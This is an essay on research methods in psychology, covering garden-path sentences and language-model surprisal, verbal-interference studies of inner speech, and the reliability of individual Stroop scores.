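| Increase in how often the eye moved back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before getting past the word when the eye moved back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

At the following word, the last of these effects rose to 584 milliseconds, while the largest prediction was still 29 milliseconds. Surprisal's predictions were therefore roughly correct when people kept reading, but off by a factor of ten or more when they went back. Larger models trained on more text predicted smaller garden-path effects, so better next-word prediction is unlikely to close the gap.

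Surprisal alone cannot explain how long readers take, even if very surprising words slow them disproportionately. Timkey and colleagues tested this by comparing words of equal surprisal. After words of 12 to 15 bits in the ordinary sentences, readers who went back took about 800 milliseconds to get past the next word. After critical words in the same range, they took about 1,840 milliseconds.

A weakness of this analysis is that people were randomly assigned a version of each sentence, but whether they looked back depended on the reader, and they did so about twice as often in garden-path sentences. When they kept going, they may have happened to guess the right structure, or may not have been paying much attention. This selection could partly explain the good match between surprisal and forward reading. Timkey and colleagues also analysed all the readings together, with broadly similar results,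 so the overall failure of surprisal does not depend on the split, but the claim that surprisal fully explains forward reading is less secure.

Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They combined six experiments that used four methods, including one in which people build a sentence by choosing between two possible next words. Their statistical model allows that on any given trial a reader may be inattentive, avoid the wrong structure, or fall for it and then either repair it or carry on. They estimate that noticing the problem adds only 11 to 18 milliseconds, while stopping to repair the sentence without looking back adds 441 to 494. An average effect of 150 milliseconds may therefore match almost no reader's actual delay on a single sentence.

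Their model predicted new data much better than surprisal did, and adding surprisal improved its predictions slightly. Both processes probably play a part. It is less clear what triggers the repair. One proposal is that readers detect a conflict between two interpretations, which is why some researchers have placed Stroop trials just before garden-path sentences.

### A language model trained on the slowdowns

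All these tests assume that a language model's probabilities resemble a reader's. If they don't, surprisal theory could be right while the models misestimate what people expect. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) set out to build a model with more suitable probabilities.

They trained GPT-2 further on the sentences from Huang and colleagues until its surprisal matched people's reading times. They then tested it on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs and critical words. Before the extra training, the smallest version of GPT-2 accounted for 7 to 19 per cent of the slowdown, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it accounted for 73 to 83 per cent and ranked the sentence types correctly by difficulty.

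After training on garden-path sentences, the model predicted reading times on natural text better than before in all three collections that Yoshida and colleagues tried. A model that had merely memorised the garden-path sentences would probably have become worse at everything else. Training on one type of garden-path sentence also helped with the other two. For instance, a model trained only on sentences without "who was" predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for those without "that", up from 9.6.

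These results weaken the argument that surprisal cannot explain garden-path effects because no model has managed it, but they give less support to the claim that people have such probabilities in their heads. The new model learned from reading times, which the theory is supposed to predict, and became worse at predicting the next word. On one collection of stories, the original model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 53 equally likely words, and the new model's to choosing among 80. If surprisal is supposed to reflect how often people have met words in similar contexts, the new model measures it less well than the original.

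Yoshida and colleagues recognize that surprisal theory might be impossible to refute if researchers can train a model in any way they like. According to the theory, some set of probabilities predicts reading times, but the theory includes no method for finding that set, so researchers might always find one that works.

Yoshida and colleagues found that the method cannot reproduce every slowdown, at least with the amount of data they used. People are slower at the verb in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Most psychologists attribute this to memory, since the reader of the first version has to recall "the reporter" from further back. When Yoshida and colleagues trained models to reproduce this difference, leaving out any spillover from earlier words, the best model captured only 22 per cent of it, and most of the models became worse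 at predicting natural reading.

### Fewer structures or larger updates

Other researchers have tried to revise the theory while keeping its basic idea. Some suggest that people can hold only a few possible structures in mind, while language models can in effect hold many. If so, someone who has already dropped the right structure should be much more surprised by "remained".

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with models that build explicit sentence structures, varying how many a model could keep at once from 1 to 1,000. The predicted effects were largest when it kept between about two and ten, as the suggestion implies, but they were still far too small. They remained too small even when the researchers removed every correct structure by hand, leaving only mistaken ones. The models apparently just assign a low probability to a word that makes a sentence ungrammatical, whereas a person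 stops at it. On ordinary sentences, the models predicted reading times better when they kept more structures, so no single limit suits both kinds of text.

Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, propose measuring only how much a word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence's structure. Surprisal also includes how unexpected the particular word is. "The dog chased the table" is more surprising than "The dog chased the cat", although the two sentences have the same structure. In the earlier example, "remained" had a surprisal of 10 bits. About 5.6 of those bits come from switching from the structure with a 98 per cent chance to the one with a 2 per cent chance. The other 4.3 come from seeing "remained" instead of another verb that would have fitted just as well.

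Their measure was the only one they tested that put the three types of sentence in the right order. It did so even when they estimated its effect on reading times from ordinary sentences alone, so researchers can learn something about garden paths from natural text once they have a better idea of what to measure. The evidence is still thin, because three types can come in only six orders, and a measure that ordered them at random would be right one time in six. The predicted slowdowns were also too small, and the measure did not predict which sentences within a type were harder.

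One detail of their program shows how a laboratory task can shape a theory. The program is given the number of words still to come because participants in self-paced reading can count the dashes that mark them, but someone listening to a friend does not have this information.

### Are the sentences too strange?

A critic could accept all these results and still doubt that they apply much to everyday reading. Writers usually put in the comma, and speakers mark the end of a clause with a pause or a change of pitch. Context also helps. In a story about two girls, one of whom had eaten lamb for dinner, readers would naturally take "the girl fed the lamb" to mean that girl. Paape and Vasishth reported in 2025 that context reduces garden-path effects without eliminating them.

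Huang and colleagues searched a large collection of American English and used only verbs that they had found at least once in the ambiguous construction. Their examples included "Before the cousins moved it was a different story", from a literary magazine, and a sentence from *The Lancet* about patients "assigned conventional therapy". Writers do produce these structures, though neither example seems likely to confuse anyone for long.

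Mook's defence applies here because surprisal theory is meant to cover every sentence that people read, so a clear failure on strange sentences counts against it, however rare they are. But the experiments don't show how often people need reanalysis in a normal day, and readers of a well-edited newspaper may never need it.

Another objection is that participants who read a dozen garden-path sentences in half an hour may come to expect them. Prasad and Linzen, in *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading*, found that the garden-path effect shrank by about 1 per cent with each such sentence a participant read.

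This need not mean that people were learning anything about grammar. People get faster at pressing the key with practice, and they have more room to speed up on slow sentences. If practice cuts everyone's reading times by 20 per cent, a garden-path sentence might go from 500 to 400 milliseconds per word and its control from 400 to 320. The effect then falls from 100 to 80 milliseconds, although nobody's expectations have changed.

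To separate the two explanations, Prasad and Linzen ran a study with 642 participants. One group began with a mixture of garden-path and ordinary sentences, and the other with ordinary sentences only, so both had practice with the key. When both groups then read new garden-path sentences, the effect was slightly smaller in the first group. People seem to adjust their expectations, but the adjustment is so small that Prasad and Linzen recommend about 800 participants to detect it. This may explain why an earlier study with 80 people found hints of this learning and a later one with 423 found none.

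Adaptation is a poor reason to dismiss garden-path effects, because it makes them smaller. An experiment with many garden-path sentences will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of meeting one unexpectedly. For this reason, Huang and colleagues showed each participant only four sentences of each type.

The choice of sentences probably matters more than adaptation. The 22 milliseconds in the earlier table came from 73 people who each read 20 garden-path sentences in Prasad and Linzen's first experiment. The comparable average in Huang and colleagues' data is over 100 milliseconds. At 1 per cent per sentence, adaptation could account for only a small part of that gap. Prasad and Linzen later replaced 27 of their 40 sentences, because in some of them an earlier phrase revealed the structure. In "The calico cat licked in the alley ran into the street", for example, "in the alley" suggests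 that something licked the cat. They also discarded any word that took longer than 2,000 milliseconds to read, while Huang and colleagues allowed 7,000, which keeps more of the long pauses that reanalysis would produce.

### What would settle the dispute

Supporters of surprisal theory could start by saying which language models count as a fair test. Yoshida and colleagues suggest limiting the models' training data, perhaps to the amount of text a person encounters while growing up. They also suggest treating the competing structures as really existing in the brain, so that researchers could look for them there. Either proposal would allow evidence to show that the theory is wrong.

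Yoshida and colleagues should also test their model on the eye-tracking data. So far they have tested it only on self-paced reading, which combines all the delays. Ordinary models already predict about the right delay for people who keep reading. A model that assigns "remained" a much lower probability might predict the rereading correctly but predict much too long a delay in forward reading. If it predicted both correctly, using conversions estimated from ordinary sentences, the case for a separate repair process would be much weaker.

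A different study would be needed to test whether reanalysis matters outside the laboratory. Researchers could collect several hundred garden-path sentences that writers produced by accident, leave each in its original paragraph, and create a control version by adding the missing comma or "that". People would read one version or the other while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. If they still returned to earlier words more often than surprisal predicts, reanalysis would be part of ordinary reading. If the difference disappeared, reanalysis would look more like an ability that people have but seldom use. The study would use natural text, but researchers would know which sentences to collect only because of the work on constructed ones.

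## Does a task isolate the process it is named after? Evidence from verbal interference

Garden-path researchers can add a comma to a sentence and leave everything else as it was. Researchers who want to know whether people think in words cannot temporarily remove a participant's language, so they keep it busy instead. Someone who has to repeat "the, the, the" while solving a puzzle can hardly talk through the puzzle at the same time. If inner speech, the silent talking that many people do in their heads, helps with the puzzle, the repetition should make the puzzle harder to solve.

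Psychologists have used verbal interference to argue that people rely on language to find hidden objects, tell shades of blue apart and remember exact numbers. They can usually be confident that the extra task, or load, caused the errors. But repeating words takes effort and attention as well as language, so they may be wrong about which feature of the load was responsible. This is a problem of construct validity, which even a tightly controlled experiment can have.

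### Why researchers need a second load

Suppose people solve 90 per cent of a set of puzzles when they have no other task. The puzzles need no language, but the researcher does not know this. The table gives invented results for four loads.

| | Easy load | Hard load |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbal** | 85% (repeating "the") | 65% (repeating a news broadcast as it plays) |
| **Non-verbal** | 85% (tapping one finger) | 65% (clapping a changing rhythm as it plays) |

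A researcher who tests only the news broadcast will see performance fall by 25 percentage points and may conclude that the puzzles need inner speech. Adding finger tapping as a control seems to support this mistaken conclusion, since people do 20 points better while tapping than while repeating the news. The researcher can see that the words made no difference only by comparing the broadcast with the rhythm, which is equally hard.

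This problem arose in research on counting. *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1987 study by Robert Logie and Alan Baddeley in which people made many counting errors while repeating "the" but far fewer while tapping a finger. In 2005 Lana Trick made both tasks harder by having people alternate between two letters or between two fingers. Both tasks then interfered substantially with counting, so tapping one finger may have been too easy to be a fair control.

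An extra task can impair performance generally, not just through the process it is meant to disrupt. Dorchies, Muchembled and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the cognitive architecture of verbal fluency*, asked 487 people to produce words while doing one of several other tasks, each meant to interfere with a different process, such as meaning, sound or speed. All of the tasks reduced the number of words produced. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* compares verbal interference with talking on a mobile phone while driving, which can impair drivers as badly as alcohol, even though nobody thinks steering depends on talking to oneself.

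A verbal load can have general and specific effects at once. Fargier and Laganaro (2016), in *Neurophysiological Modulations of Non-Verbal and Verbal Dual-Tasks Interference during Word Planning*, recorded brain activity while people named pictures and heard either tones or syllables. Tones and syllables changed this activity similarly at around 240 milliseconds. Only syllables produced a later change, which started about 350 milliseconds before people spoke.

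Besides matching the verbal load in difficulty, the non-verbal load should not disrupt any other process that the main task needs. A jigsaw puzzle requires spatial thinking, so picturing shapes might disrupt it more than repeating words does, even if people also use words to solve it.

### Repeating, shadowing and remembering digits

Most researchers explain verbal interference with Baddeley's theory of the phonological loop, a part of short-term memory that deals with speech sounds. The loop consists of a store, where sounds fade within a few seconds, and a rehearsal process that refreshes them by silently repeating them. Longer words take longer to rehearse, which is Baddeley's explanation for the effect that Ellis and Hennelly later found in Welsh children. The three common verbal loads affect the loop differently.

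| Load | What the participant does | What psychologists think it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Articulatory suppression | Repeats a syllable, a word or a short series such as "a, b, c" | Rehearsal, and silently naming pictures or printed words |
| Shadowing | Listens to a recording of speech and repeats it as it plays | Rehearsal and the store, and probably also the choice of words and building of phrases |
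| Verbal memory load | Keeps a string of digits in mind for a later test | Space in the store, and rehearsal whenever the participant refreshes the digits |

Someone can repeat "the" and still think of the word "blue", so language may help with a task even when suppression doesn't impair performance. Shadowing occupies more of the language system, but it also takes more attention. With a memory load, a participant can stop rehearsing the digits for a few seconds and use the phonological loop for something else.

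The label "verbal interference" also covers tasks in which people judge rhymes, alternate between months and days, or answer questions such as "What is your name?" *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a review from 2026, finds so many versions of suppression that choosing a suitable one is not straightforward. It also describes studies of visual memory that use suppression only to stop participants from memorising pictures by naming them. These studies are easier to interpret because the researcher needs the load to block naming but does not have to prove that naming was important.

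### Lost in a room with a blue wall

The best-known claim based on shadowing concerns how people work out which way they are facing. In a rectangular room, diagonally opposite corners have the same shape. If one has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the other. In 1986 Ken Cheng showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, disoriented them and let them search. They went to the correct corner and the opposite one about equally often, although brightness and smell distinguished the two. Children under two did the same in a room with one blue wall. Adults used the blue wall to pick the right corner.

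Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, proposed that rats and toddlers can register "left" and "blue" separately, and that language lets people combine the two in a phrase such as "left of the blue wall". They tested 16 students in a chamber about the size of a double bed, with one blue wall. An experimenter hid some keys in a corner, had the student turn around at least ten times with closed eyes, and asked where the keys were. The students used the blue wall successfully when they had no other task. While shadowing newspaper articles, they chose the correct and opposite corners about equally often, as if all the walls were white.

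Hermer-Vazquez and her co-authors knew that shadowing speech might merely be distracting. They trained another 16 students to clap along with a rhythm that changed every eight beats, and these students mostly chose the right corner. To check that clapping was hard enough, the researchers had 15 other students look for a letter L among Ts while shadowing speech or clapping to a rhythm. Students were slightly slower and less accurate with clapping than with speech, but the differences were not significant.

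This was a more careful control than most. But the difficulty check tested only five students on each load, too few to show that the loads were equally difficult. The rhythm also significantly reduced correct searches, though by less than speech did. The result is therefore a difference between two impairments, and it depends heavily on how well the researchers matched the loads.

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues gave another argument that shadowing disrupts the process of combining shape and colour. When the experimenter hid an object directly behind the blue or white wall, so that the wall's colour alone identified the place, 11 of 12 shadowing students found it. Shadowing lowered accuracy on this task by at most 8 percentage points, and it reduced the use of the room's shape by about 2. The researchers calculated that if shadowing did not affect the combining process, it should lower accuracy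 by about 8 + 2 = 10 points when people needed both shape and colour. The actual loss was much larger. However, the calculation assumes that the two reductions add up, and remembering two facts together may require more attention than remembering either alone.

### Clearer instructions and a bigger room

The experimenter in the 1999 study did not tell students that they would have to find anything, only that they would see "something happening that [they] should try to notice". In *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, Ratliff and Newcombe (2005) repeated the experiment with two groups of 19 students. One group heard the same vague instructions, and the other was told exactly what the task was and had a practice trial. Another 16 students heard the vague instructions and did a spatial task instead of shadowing, in which they pictured a block letter and classified its corners,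 as in Lee Brooks's 1968 experiment.

The table gives the average number of correct searches out of four in the room with the blue wall. Someone who used only the shape of the room would average two.

| Instructions and load | Without the load | With the load |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, shadowing speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Explicit, shadowing speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague, picturing letters | 3.56 | 2.06 |

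Shadowing impaired performance somewhat when the instructions were vague, although students still used the blue wall to some extent. When the instructions were explicit, the impairment was small and not statistically significant. If people needed language to combine "left" and "blue", clearer instructions should not have helped them do it while shadowing.

The spatial load is weaker evidence against the language theory. It impaired performance more than shadowing did, but Ratliff and Newcombe did not establish that the two tasks were equally hard. Finding a corner also requires spatial memory, and people might need both spatial memory and language. However, students who were picturing letters also searched the opposite corner, so this mistake is not a special sign of missing language.

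Their comparison of instructions is also flawed, because the explicit group had a practice trial and did the conditions in varying orders, whereas the other group always shadowed first. Practice could have let students work out a rule such as "face the blue wall and go left". Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had suggested that people could learn such rules without language, given enough training. So most people might use language when a search takes them by surprise, even if they can manage without it.

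In *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), the same two researchers again reported that the effect of shadowing depended on vague instructions. In a larger room, neither the verbal nor the spatial load stopped people from using the coloured wall. Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues, in *Spatial reorientation*, likewise found that shadowing did no harm in a large square room. Bek, Varley and colleagues, in *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* (2013), found that shadowing disrupted reorientation only when the instructions were unclear and the room contained irrelevant things to look at.

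Chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys can also combine a coloured feature with the shape of a space, and none of them has words for "left" or "blue". Children aged 17 to 24 months used a coloured wall when researchers made the room four times larger. They had not had the extensive training that animals usually get in these experiments, so training cannot explain their success, as defenders of the language theory say it does for animals. The strong claim that only language can join the two kinds of information looks wrong. Researchers learned this by varying the room and the instructions, even though such changes are supposed to matter for external validity. The original experiment had kept both fixed, and its small room turned out to partly explain its result.

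### Two words for blue

The case for a role of language is stronger when the main task involves something that people readily name. Russian speakers call light blue *goluboy* and dark blue *siniy*, and have no single everyday word for both. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues tested 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers. On each trial, participants saw three blue squares and indicated as fast as possible which of two matched the third. Everyone completed 136 trials with no load, 136 with a verbal load and 136 with a spatial load, in random order.

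Russian speakers were faster when the two blues had different Russian names than when they shared one. This advantage disappeared while they kept digits in mind, but not while they remembered a spatial pattern. English speakers showed no such advantage in any condition.

The verbal load removed the difference between two kinds of trial, which is stronger evidence than a simple drop in performance would be. A load that was merely distracting should slow people down for all pairs of colours, whether or not the pair crossed the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*. General distraction might still hide a small advantage by making responses slower and more variable, so the spatial load matters as well.

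*What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* distinguishes two possible explanations. Years of speaking Russian might permanently make a person better at seeing the boundary between light and dark blue, or the words might come to mind automatically during each judgement and influence it. A brief verbal load should affect only the second process, so the result favours that explanation. There may be lasting effects as well. *Language and Color Perception* describes brain recordings in which speakers of Greek, which also has two basic words for blue, reacted more strongly than English speakers to a change between light and dark blue.

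Lupyan (2009) found a similarly selective effect in a task where people pick the odd one out of several items. People who have lost language after a brain injury often struggle to choose by a single feature such as colour or size. Healthy participants with a verbal load had the same difficulty, but could still judge which things belong together in everyday life. A visual and spatial load did not produce this pattern.

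### Counting balloons without words

The Pirahã, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. They can lay out one object for each object they see, but make errors when they have to remember how many there were. Frank and colleagues wondered whether English speakers would make the same errors if they could not use number words.

Thirty-five English speakers in the Boston area shadowed radio news while an experimenter set out between 4 and 12 spools of thread. They then had to put down the same number of balloons. With the spools in plain view, both they and the Pirahã were nearly perfect. In the hardest version, the experimenter dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup. Both groups made many errors, although the English speakers made fewer.

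The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. Animals, infants, and adults without time to count all seem to estimate quantities with errors that grow in proportion to the quantity. If the standard deviation of their answers is 0.6 for 4 objects, it will be about 1.8 for 12. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the quantity, is 0.15 in both cases.

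Counting leads to a different pattern. Suppose someone counts aloud but has a 5 per cent chance of skipping each object. Their counts of *n* objects then have a mean of 0.95*n* and a standard deviation of √(*n* × 0.05 × 0.95). The coefficient of variation is 0.44 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.11, for 4 objects and 0.75 ÷ 11.4, or about 0.07, for 12. A coefficient that falls as the number of objects grows therefore suggests counting with slips, whereas a level one suggests estimation.

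In the cup task, English speakers who were shadowing the news relied on estimation, like the Pirahã. If they had still been counting while distracted, the coefficient should have fallen. This first experiment had no condition without shadowing, because pilot tests had convinced the researchers that people would make almost no errors. In a later experiment, they matched the difficulty of a verbal and a spatial load for each participant separately. The verbal load impaired performance more and produced a different pattern of errors. Matching individually is an improvement because a spatial task that is easy for one person may be very hard for another.

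The two groups differed when the line of spools was hidden or at right angles to the balloons. The English speakers still did well, apparently by improvising strategies such as remembering the length of the line. Interfering with people's use of number words therefore does not give them the habits of people who have never had number words.

### Telling oneself what to do next

Inner speech may also help people remember what to do next. In 2003 Michael Emerson and Akira Miyake had people work through lists of arithmetic problems, alternating between addition and subtraction. Switching takes longer than doing the same operation throughout. Repeating "a, b, c" increased this extra time considerably, but tapping a foot did not have the same effect. The increase was smaller when plus and minus signs showed people which operation came next.

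Foot tapping is probably easier than reciting letters, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. The effect of the signs is better evidence. The verbal load was equally hard with and without them, but people had less need to remind themselves what to do when the signs were on the page.

In 2023, Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan published a systematic review of 101 verbal interference studies. They found good evidence that inner speech helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names, remind themselves what to do, and keep track of mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps people combine information from different sources, reason about fine visual detail, or work out what others are thinking. The weaker evidence on combining information fits what later researchers found in the room with the blue wall.

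The review included only studies with at least one control task, but that control could be a second main task rather than a non-verbal load. Many psychologists have therefore used a verbal load without comparing it with an equally hard non-verbal one. The studies that Nedergaard and her colleagues excluded for having no control were presumably even less reliable. The review's positive conclusions are most convincing for tasks like switching, where the harm from a verbal load depends on how useful words would be.

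### People who report little inner speech

If inner speech helps with a task, we might expect people who have little of it to do the task badly. In 2024 Nedergaard and Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported very little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. They proposed the name anendophasia for the lack of an inner voice. The group with little inner speech remembered fewer words and had more trouble judging whether the names of two pictures rhymed. But the two groups switched between tasks equally well, and names had the same influence on their visual judgements.

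The result for switching seems to contradict Emerson and Miyake, but people without much inner speech may have found another method. Nedergaard mentioned participants who tapped one finger for one type of problem and a different finger for the other. People who have always done without verbal reminders have had years to develop such methods, while a participant who suddenly has to recite the alphabet has had only a few minutes.

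Self-reports are also an uncertain measure of inner speech. A person may use the sounds of words without experiencing a voice, or may describe as "talking to myself" what someone else would call thinking. The study compared existing groups, which may have differed in other ways too. Its design avoids the distraction that a verbal load causes, but it lacks random assignment, which is an advantage of interference experiments.

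### What a temporary block cannot show

A child might need language to develop an ability that an adult can use without it. So even if shadowing doesn't impair adults' performance, children may still need language to develop the ability.

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues cite a study of children aged five to seven, who had to find an object to the left or right of a coloured wall. Children who used the words "left" and "right" correctly when speaking were more successful. Age, non-verbal intelligence and vocabulary did not predict success. This could mean that the words help, or that children learn the words once they can think about left and right.

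Better evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children brought together in schools began to create a new sign language in the 1970s. In 2010 Jennie Pyers and her colleagues compared adults who had learned the language in its early years with younger adults who had learned a richer version. The older group described left and right less consistently and made more errors in finding hidden objects after being disoriented. Immaturity cannot explain their errors, because they were adults with plenty of experience of rooms. However, the two groups also differed in age and probably in schooling.

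A block can mislead in the other direction when people switch methods in response. If the new method works well, as remembering the length of a line did for the English speakers in Boston, the researcher will underestimate how much they normally use words. If it works badly, the errors reflect a makeshift method that people may never use outside the experiment. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically*, a 2026 comparison of English and Mandarin speakers, relies on the standard reasoning that a difference between speakers of two languages should disappear under verbal interference if it depends on silent naming. That reasoning is sound only if the interference stops the naming and changes little else.

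### What would settle the question

A better experiment would have each participant do the main task with several verbal and several non-verbal loads, from easy to hard, instead of one of each. The researchers would measure how demanding each load is for that person, using two or three other tasks that need neither words nor spatial memory, and then plot success on the main task against the difficulty of the load. If verbal loads only distract people, the verbal and non-verbal results should fall on the same line. If the main task needs language, people should do worse with a verbal load than with an equally difficult non-verbal load, at every level of difficulty.

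For the room with the blue wall, experimenters should include both rhythms and pictured letters among the non-verbal loads, to distinguish a need for language from a need for spatial memory. They should also randomly assign people to vague or explicit instructions and to a small or large room, and give everyone the same amount of practice. A verbal effect that appeared only with vague instructions in a small room would show that people sometimes use words to remember a corner. If the effect also appeared with explicit instructions in a large room, it would again support the claim that people need words to remember the corner.

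Researchers could include people who report little inner speech in the same experiment. If a verbal load disrupts only inner speech, it should impair these people's performance less than other people's, relative to an equally hard non-verbal load. If it impairs both groups equally, either the reports are wrong or the load disrupts something other than inner speech.

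## Does a robust laboratory effect say anything about individuals? Evidence from the Stroop task

Researchers still argue over whether shadowing speech disrupts language or only attention, but hardly anyone doubts the Stroop effect. Practically every laboratory that has looked has found that people name a word's ink colour more slowly when the word spells a different colour. Partly because the effect is so dependable, psychologists also use the task to measure individuals. The score is usually the extra time a patient or job applicant takes on conflicting words, and a low score is supposed to indicate good self-control.

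An experimenter only needs an effect that most people show, but someone who wants to rank individuals needs people to differ and the same people to score high or low when retested.

### Stroop's three experiments

Psychologists in the early 1930s knew that people take longer to name colours than to read colour words, and disagreed about why. In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935), J. Ridley Stroop, a doctoral student at George Peabody College, tested whether each activity interfered with the other. He used sheets of 100 colour words, none of them printed in the colour it named. "Red", for example, appeared equally often in blue, green, brown and purple.

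In the first experiment, 70 students read the words aloud, once from the coloured sheets and once from sheets printed in black. In the second, 100 students named the ink colours of the words and the colours of solid squares. Half the students in each experiment did the tasks in one order and half in the reverse order, to balance the effects of practice and tiredness.

| Task (100 items) | Without conflict | With conflict | Difference |
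|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words | 41 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Naming colours | 63.3 seconds | 110.3 seconds | 47 seconds |

Stroop did not consider the 2.3-second difference reliable. It would pass the usual threshold today, at about two and a half standard errors, but it is only a twentieth as large as the other difference.

The squares were not an ideal control because they removed the word as well as the conflict, so some of the 47-second difference may come from the presence of any word. Later experimenters usually compare conflicting words with matching ones ("blue" in blue ink) or with unrelated words such as "ship".

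In the third experiment, 32 students practised naming the ink of conflicting words for eight days, 200 words a day. Their time for 50 words fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. They also became about 4 seconds faster at naming plain colours, so the interference, which is the difference between the two times, fell from roughly 21 seconds to 8. The practice made them much slower at reading words printed in conflicting ink, though most of this new interference disappeared within a day. Stroop concluded that the original imbalance came from training, because people nearly always respond to a word by reading it, whereas a colour may also prompt them to admire something, reach for it or avoid it.

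### Three explanations

In 1990 Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland turned the idea about training into a computer model. Its two pathways, one from the ink colour and one from the word, lead to the same set of responses. Training strengthens the connections in a pathway, and they trained the model far more on reading than on naming colours. Attention is a further input that makes one pathway more responsive than the other.

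When the model names the ink, attention boosts the colour pathway, but the word pathway is strong enough that some of its signal still gets through and delays the answer. When the model reads, the unattended colour signal is too weak to interfere. One difference in training therefore explains both rows of Stroop's table. The model also reproduced a 1988 experiment in which Colin MacLeod and Dunbar taught people to call unfamiliar shapes by colour names. At first the ink colour interfered with naming the shapes, but after twenty days of practice the shapes interfered with naming the ink.

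The 1990 model does not explain what determines how much attention the colour gets. In 2001, Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues proposed an explanation called conflict monitoring. Their model measures conflict by multiplying the activations of competing responses. If "red" and "blue" are both at 0.5, the product is 0.25, but if they are at 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.09. In the model, high conflict on one trial strengthens attention to the ink colour on the next. This would explain why the Stroop effect tends to be smaller just after a conflicting word, a pattern called conflict adaptation.

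A rival explanation is that participants learn which words go with which responses. Suppose an experiment uses four colours, and the word matches its ink on half the trials. "Red" then appears in red ink half the time and in each of the other three colours a sixth of the time. A participant who has learned this, perhaps without noticing, will get ready to press the red key on seeing "red". That speeds up matching trials and slows down conflicting ones. In 2007 James Schmidt and his colleagues found such learning even with words unrelated to colour. People responded faster when a word appeared in its most frequent ink.

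Learning cannot explain the whole effect. On Stroop's sheets the ink never matched the colour that the word named, so anyone who learned the pairings should have found the task slightly easier. Learning is a stronger alternative explanation for conflict adaptation, because consecutive trials often share words or colours. *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task* (2026) reports an experiment designed to minimise such confounds. Conflict adaptation still occurred, even with gaps of up to five seconds between trials, so attention probably does adjust.

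All three explanations give reason to doubt that the score measures self-control. In the 1990 model, a weak reader would have a small Stroop effect without controlling attention particularly well. So might someone who was slow to learn the pairings.

### What makes a score reliable

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that experimenters and people who design tests mean different things by "reliable". For an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that replicates. In a project where many laboratories repeated the same set of experiments, the Stroop effect appeared in every attempt, while most of the other effects appeared much less consistently.

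Nearly every individual also shows the Stroop effect. Viviani, Visalli and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison between different variants of the spatial Stroop task*, gave 72 people six versions of the task. In each version, people reported the direction of an arrow and ignored something else, such as its position. All 72 were slower when the two conflicted in three of the versions, and 92 per cent were slower even in the weakest version.

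For a test designer, a reliable score is one that puts people in the same order each time. The usual measure of retest reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

The variance between people is how much their true effects differ. Error variance comes from scores that rise for some people and fall for others between sessions, and session variance comes from changes that affect everyone, such as practice. An ICC of 1 means that scores do not change between sessions, and an ICC near 0 means that a person's first score barely predicts the second.

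Suppose that 50 people have an average Stroop effect of 60 milliseconds and that there is no variance between sessions. The last column of the table gives *t*, the number of standard errors between the average effect and zero. The researcher finds the standard error by adding the two variances, dividing by 50, and taking the square root, then divides 60 by the standard error to get *t*.

| Variance between people | Error variance | ICC | *t* |
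|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms² | 100 ms² | 0.50 | 30 |
| 900 ms² | 100 ms² | 0.90 | 13.4 |
| 180 ms² | 20 ms² | 0.90 | 30 |
| 900 ms² | 900 ms² | 0.50 | 10 |

The measurements in the first two rows are equally precise. People differ more in the second row, which makes them easier to rank but makes the average effect less certain. Hedge and colleagues think this explains why so many famous tasks rank people badly, a result they call the reliability paradox. Experimenters have spent decades keeping the tasks that produce much the same effect in everyone and dropping the rest.

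Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, replies that it is not really a paradox, because the *t* value depends on the sum of the two variances and the ICC on their ratio, and the sum does not determine the ratio. The third row has a robust effect and a reliable score, and the fourth has less of both. Krajcsi also notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated the problem with tasks that subtract one condition from another, so nobody knows how common it is among robust effects in general. In a counterexample from Viviani and colleagues, the two task versions with the largest effects, of about 130 milliseconds, also had the most reliable scores within a session, and people differed more on them than on the other four.

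The first two rows could also describe one task given to two groups, such as a class of students and a sample of adults of all ages. An ICC measured in one population therefore may not hold for the same task in another.

### How reliable are Stroop scores?

Hedge and colleagues gave students several standard tasks twice, three weeks apart. The Stroop task had 240 matching, 240 conflicting and 240 unrelated words. Its intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two sessions was 0.60 among 47 students and 0.66 among 56 others, but with so few people the true value could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. The standard error of one student's score was 21 milliseconds in the first group and 24 in the second, so chance would often shift a student's score by 30 milliseconds between sessions.

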